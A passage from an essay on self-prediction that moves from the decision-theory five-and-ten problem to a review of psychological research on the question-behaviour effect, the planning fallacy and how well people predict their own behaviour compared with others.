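People seldom have this trouble with other programs. In the comments on *On decision-prediction fixed points*, one reader says that even if he knows exactly what a chess program will do, he can still ask what would happen if it made another move. The post's author replies that for someone who knew every logical consequence, supposing another move would make the system inconsistent, so everything would be provable. They are probably thinking of different questions. The reader can put the piece on another square and play on from there, without asking how the program could have moved it there. That is enough for chess, where the rest of the game depends on the position, unless the opponent has prepared by studying the program's code.

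Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about whoever sets a decision problem. To say which option is best, that person has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and can imagine replacing the agent with a different one. An agent inside the world isn't given that division. They use the five-and-ten problem because it is so simple that a failure in it suggests we don't understand how anyone works out what an action would lead to, not to warn that future machines will choose $5 over $10.

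People take the $10, and they may know beforehand that they will. Asked to imagine taking the $5, someone might say "I'd have to be blind!" This conclusion is odd but harmless, because taking the $5 still looks worse than taking the $10. The agent that takes the $5 has an equally odd belief about taking the $10, and because of that belief it never takes the $10 and never finds out that the belief is wrong.

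## Experiments in which people predict themselves

Researchers can easily check people's predictions about themselves, unlike the program's belief about the $10, by recording the predictions and then seeing what people do. The psychologist Steven Sherman did this in 1980 and found that people predicted their own behaviour badly, and that making a prediction changed how they behaved.

### Errors that partly erase themselves

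Sherman asked one group of people whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% said they would. When they later received a real request, 31% agreed. Among people who received the same request without first making a prediction, only 4% agreed.

The forecast of 49% was therefore 45 points higher than the share of people who would have agreed to help if nobody had asked for a forecast, but only 18 points higher than the 31% of forecasters who went on to agree. Sherman called such errors self-erasing, although making the forecast erased only part of this one. Sherman counted people who agreed to collect money, which is easier than spending three hours doing it.

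The difference was reversed for a socially undesirable act. Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016), in *The question-behaviour effect*, report that 40% of Sherman's forecasters performed the act, compared with 68% of people who had made no forecast. In both cases, people predicted that they would behave well and then behaved better than they otherwise would have. Psychologists now use "question-behaviour effect" for any change in behaviour caused by being asked about that behaviour.

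Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, tried the technique during the 1984 American presidential election. Just before the voter registration deadline, callers telephoned dormitories at Ohio State University and found 62 students who hadn't registered. They explained where and when to register to any student who didn't know. Then they drew a slip of paper to decide whether to ask the student if he or she expected to register. Of the 32 students who were asked, 69% said yes. County records confirmed that five of these 32 registered, compared with two of the other 30, a difference that could easily have been chance.

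On the evening before the election, callers repeated the procedure with 60 students who had already registered. All 32 who were asked whether they would vote said yes. Records confirmed that 26 of them did (81%), compared with 16 of the other 28 (57%). If the 32 had voted at the lower rate, about 18 would have voted, so the effect amounts to about eight students. The difference is statistically significant by the usual test but, as Greenwald and colleagues acknowledge, not by a two-sided test with a standard correction for small samples. The comparison is also flawed because the callers asked everyone who said yes for their most important reason for voting, so giving a reason, rather than making a prediction, may have led people to vote.

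A much larger marketing study, *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?* (Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein, 1993), covered more than 40,000 people, some of whom had been asked in a survey whether they intended to buy a car. Over the next six months, about 3.3% of those asked bought one, compared with 2.4% of those who hadn't been surveyed. The rate was more than a third higher among those asked, but this amounts to only about one extra buyer for every 110 people.

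### Larger samples, smaller effects

Greenwald and colleagues calculated from the Ohio result that a campaign could gain about 2,500 votes by telephoning 10,000 of its supporters. Smith, Gerber and Orlich repeated the experiment in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout* (2003), calling registered voters in a New England town just before the presidential primary of March 2000. Their sample was nearly ten times as large as the Ohio one, according to *Do You Have a Voting Plan?* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2010).

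The new design also tested predicting and giving a reason separately. According to J-PAL's summary, *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, interviewers drew cards to assign each voter to one of four groups. One group predicted whether they would vote, another gave a reason for voting, another did both, and the last answered only questions about themselves. Turnout didn't differ significantly between any of the groups. The questions also didn't affect people who vote only some of the time, who might be expected to be the easiest to influence.

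The earlier effect amounted to eight students, so its failure to reappear doesn't need a special explanation. Smith, Gerber and Orlich suggest that their results may differ from earlier ones because they studied different people. This is possible, since they studied townspeople at a primary rather than students at a general election.

Nickerson and Rogers ran a far larger experiment in 2008, with more than 280,000 people. Again, asking people whether they would vote had no significant effect. Callers asked some people to make a plan, with questions such as what time they would go and where they would be coming from, and turnout rose by about four percentage points among those they reached. So planning how to do something may help even when predicting that you will do it does not.

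Reviewers combine such studies by converting each result to an effect size, the difference between the two groups divided by the variation within them. If half of a population would do something anyway, an effect size of 0.24 means that about 60% would do it after being asked about it, and an effect size of 0.07 means about 53%. Sherman's charity result has an effect size of about 1.3, the Ohio voting result about 0.65, and the car-purchase result a little under 0.2.

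Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect*, Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, and Wilding and colleagues all pooled the evidence across every kind of behaviour. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a critical commentary on Wood's review, compare it with their own review of randomised studies of health behaviour. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) updates that review, partly because researchers had since published several large preregistered trials.

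| Review | What it pooled | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Spangenberg and colleagues | 104 published and unpublished studies | 0.28 (0.24 to 0.32) |
| Wood and colleagues | 116 published tests of intention and prediction questions | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30) |
| Wilding and colleagues | 94 tests of questions of any kind | 0.14 (0.11 to 0.18) |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | 33 randomised studies of health behaviour | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.13) |
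| Miles and colleagues | the same kind of study, up to July 2018 | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.09) |

All five averages are above zero, but the reviews limited to randomised health studies give the smallest ones. Even these may be too high, because studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. Rodrigues and colleagues point out that researchers often test the effect as a minor part of a trial about something else, and can leave it out of the report if they find nothing. In both Wood's and Wilding's data, the least precise studies tended to have the largest effects, as would be expected if small studies that found little or no effect had gone unreported. A standard correction, which estimates how many studies are missing and fills them in, reduces Wood's figure from 0.24 to 0.15 and Wilding's from 0.14 to 0.08.

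The quality of the studies matters about as much. Wilding and colleagues found an average effect of 0.07 in the 27 tests with a low risk of bias and 0.20 in the other 67. In seven studies, the effect was 0.42 when the analysis included only people who completed the questions, but 0.08 when it included everyone the researchers had meant to question. Someone who fills in a questionnaire about giving blood is probably keener to give blood than someone who throws it away, so most of the larger figure likely reflects who answered.

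The effect also varies with the setting. It was 0.33 in laboratories and 0.07 in the community, and larger among students than among most other people. For voting, the effect across eight tests was 0.06, with an interval that includes zero. Rodrigues and colleagues found only one preregistered trial in their review, and it showed no effect. Two later large trials, on bowel cancer screening and organ donation, also showed no effect.

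The most plausible conclusion is that asking people what they will do changes their behavior, but outside the laboratory usually for no more than a few in every hundred. Rodrigues and colleagues advise against recommending questionnaires as a health policy until someone has tested whether they change behavior more than a simple reminder does. That test would also show whether the prediction itself has an effect, since a question about voting also reminds people that there is an election.

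### Why a question might change behaviour

One explanation is that people want to be consistent. A student who has told a caller that she will vote may feel uncomfortable if she then stays at home. The question itself may also make her uncomfortable before the election, by reminding her that she ought to vote but didn't last time. Psychologists call this discomfort cognitive dissonance, and she can relieve it by voting.

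Wilding and colleagues describe a test of this idea that used a questionnaire about bowel cancer screening. Some people received £5 for completing it and others received nothing. The payment gave people an outside reason for what they had done, which in the classic experiments on dissonance removes the discomfort. Among those who hadn't been offered money, 97.8% returned their screening kits, compared with 94.3% of those who had and 94.5% of a control group. This fits the explanation, though the differences are only about three points. Other evidence is mixed. People who especially like to be consistent didn't respond more strongly to being asked, and Wood and colleagues found no overall link between the size of the effect and how uncomfortable they judged that breaking a prediction would be. (This last test is weak, because raters guessed at the discomfort from descriptions of the studies.)

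Social pressure is a related possibility, since people may want to please the person asking. If so, questions asked by a person should have a larger effect than questions on paper. Wood and colleagues found almost no difference, with effects of 0.22 with personal contact and 0.24 without it. Wilding and colleagues, however, found effects of 0.23 for questions asked face to face and 0.06 for questions sent by post. The studies behind these averages also differed in many other ways, so neither result is conclusive.

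Alternatively, the question may bring your attitude to mind, making it easier to recall when you have to act. In *Why does asking questions change health behaviours?* (2013), Wood, Conner and colleagues asked some of 151 university staff and students about their intentions to eat healthily. The attitudes of those who were asked to healthy food then came to mind more easily, as measured by response speed. The researchers also secretly measured what they ate as a snack. Wilding and colleagues report that how easily the attitude came to mind accounted for a link between being asked the question and snacking.

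On this account, a question should make people less likely to choose things they dislike. In one experiment, a general question about buying chocolate bars had this effect, and it also made people more likely to choose bars they liked. But in another study, questions about giving blood still affected donations a year later, which is hard to explain by a briefly refreshed attitude.

Sherman suggested that people who make a prediction imagine themselves performing the act, and recall this mental script when they get the chance to perform it. If so, effects should be larger for acts that are easier to picture. Wood and colleagues found the opposite, using ratings of how well the wording of each question matched people's likely attitudes. Spangenberg and colleagues found some support for each of the main types of explanation and think several mechanisms may be at work.

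These results don't clearly show that predicting an act has a larger effect than stating an intention to perform it. In Wood's review, prediction questions had an effect of 0.29 and intention questions one of 0.12, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Wilding and colleagues found effects of 0.25 for predictions and 0.23 for intentions. People may not distinguish much between the two kinds of question, since they are likely to answer "yes, of course" to both "Do you expect to vote?" and "Do you intend to vote?"

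### What the callers measured

That ambiguity limits what the experiments can contribute to the dispute about act credences. When students said they didn't know, the callers in Ohio pressed them for a yes or a no. All 32 students asked for a prediction said yes, although fewer than two thirds of the students in the other group voted. A student who was thinking only about the evidence might have said "probably", but the question didn't allow that answer. Her yes could have been a forecast, a promise or a decision made on the telephone. If it was a decision, turnout could have risen without any belief making itself true.

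The control groups create another difficulty. Nobody asked their members for a forecast, but many may have had one anyway, since someone who intended to vote the next day presumably expected to. The experiments therefore compare people who were asked with people who weren't, which is different from comparing people with and without a credence.

The predictions were also made too early to test Levi's view. He objected only to credences about a present choice, but the students answered a day before they could vote, and the car buyers had six months to buy. A researcher would have to get a probability from someone in the middle of choosing and show that the request hadn't hurried or changed the choice. Bets failed as a measure of act credences for much the same reason.

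### Daffodils and deadlines

Asking people what they intend to do changes their behaviour, so surveys of intentions make people look better at predicting themselves than they are. An article on MarketingProfs, a website for marketing professionals, describes studies of people who bought groceries, cars and computers. The correlation between intentions and purchases was 58% higher among people who had answered a survey than among similar people who hadn't, whose intentions the researchers estimated.

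Even with this help, people often predict themselves less accurately than they predict others. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students about an upcoming charity sale of daffodils. The students predicted, on average, that 56% of their fellow students would buy at least one flower, while 83% said they would buy one themselves. When the sale took place, 43% did. The forecasts were 40 points too high for the students themselves but only 13 points too high for everyone else.

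Epley and Dunning found that students expected to give an average of $2.44 of a $5 payment to charity, and expected others to give $1.83. Actual gifts averaged $1.53. They also found that people used information about how others had behaved when predicting a stranger, but largely ignored it when predicting themselves.

One would expect this pattern if people answer a question about themselves by considering the reasons for acting. Buying a daffodil is cheap and helps a good cause, so the student decides that she would buy one, much as the guest at the bed and breakfast decided about toast. She can't decide for the other students, so she has to think about what students are usually like. But vanity would produce the same figures, because a student who likes to think of herself as more generous than average would also give the higher number for herself.

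Vanity is a less obvious explanation for mistakes about time. People tend to underestimate how long a task will take, even when they know that similar tasks have overrun. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this tendency the planning fallacy in 1979. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55. Even when asked how long the work would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, they gave an average answer of only 49 days. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

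Buehler and colleagues also asked people to think aloud while they made such predictions. They mostly described how the work would go and seldom mentioned how long similar work had taken them before. When they did remember missing a deadline, they tended to blame something unusual that wouldn't happen again, such as a broken computer. Observers who predicted how long someone else would take paid more attention to that person's past, but they overestimated the time. Overestimating is still safer than underestimating for someone who needs to know the latest date a thesis might arrive.

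### When people know themselves better

People know something about their own likely behavior that these averages don't show. Suppose ten students are asked whether they will buy a daffodil, and four of them will in fact buy one. Eight say yes, including all four buyers, so their answers predict twice as many sales as there will be. A stranger who knows that about 40% of students buy a flower would predict the total correctly, but couldn't tell which students will buy. The students' answers at least rule out the two who said no. The stranger's estimate is therefore more useful for deciding how many flowers to order, while the students' answers are more useful for deciding whom to approach.

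Epley and Dunning drew this distinction in their 2006 paper, *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction*. Across four experiments, people's predictions about themselves tended to be more biased than their predictions about others, meaning that the average prediction was further from the truth. But self-predictions tended to be better at distinguishing the people who would act from those who wouldn't. Which kind of prediction is more accurate overall depends on whether bias or the ability to distinguish between people matters more in the case at hand.

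An observer who knows you well may have some of your knowledge about yourself without your bias. In 1999 Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross asked students, their roommates and their parents how long the students' romantic relationships would last. The students were more confident but tended to be less accurate. Yet when all three groups rated the quality of the relationship, the students' ratings best predicted whether it would last. The students had the most useful information but didn't fully use it in their forecasts.

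People seem to predict their own everyday habits about as well as their friends do. Simine Vazire and Matthias Mehl (2008) had people wear a recorder that sampled the sounds around them for four days, and used the recordings to measure how much they did things like talking and laughing. Close acquaintances had predicted the results about as accurately as the people themselves. Each also knew things the other didn't, so their combined predictions could be more accurate than either's alone.

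An observer who has your record may be able to predict what you will do without knowing you. *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (Rogers and Aida, 2013) compared what people told pollsters with official records of who voted. Many who said they would vote did not, and many who said they would not vote did. These errors partly cancel out, so a poll can get the turnout roughly right while being wrong about many individuals. People were more accurate when they predicted that they would do what they usually did, and whether someone had voted in the past was a better guide than what they said.

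Both the person and the observer can consult that record, but people seem to need prompting to use it. In one of Buehler's experiments, participants first recalled how long similar tasks had taken them, then described how the new task could plausibly turn out the same way. Their predictions were no longer too optimistic. Recalling the earlier tasks without connecting them to the new one wasn't enough to remove the optimism.
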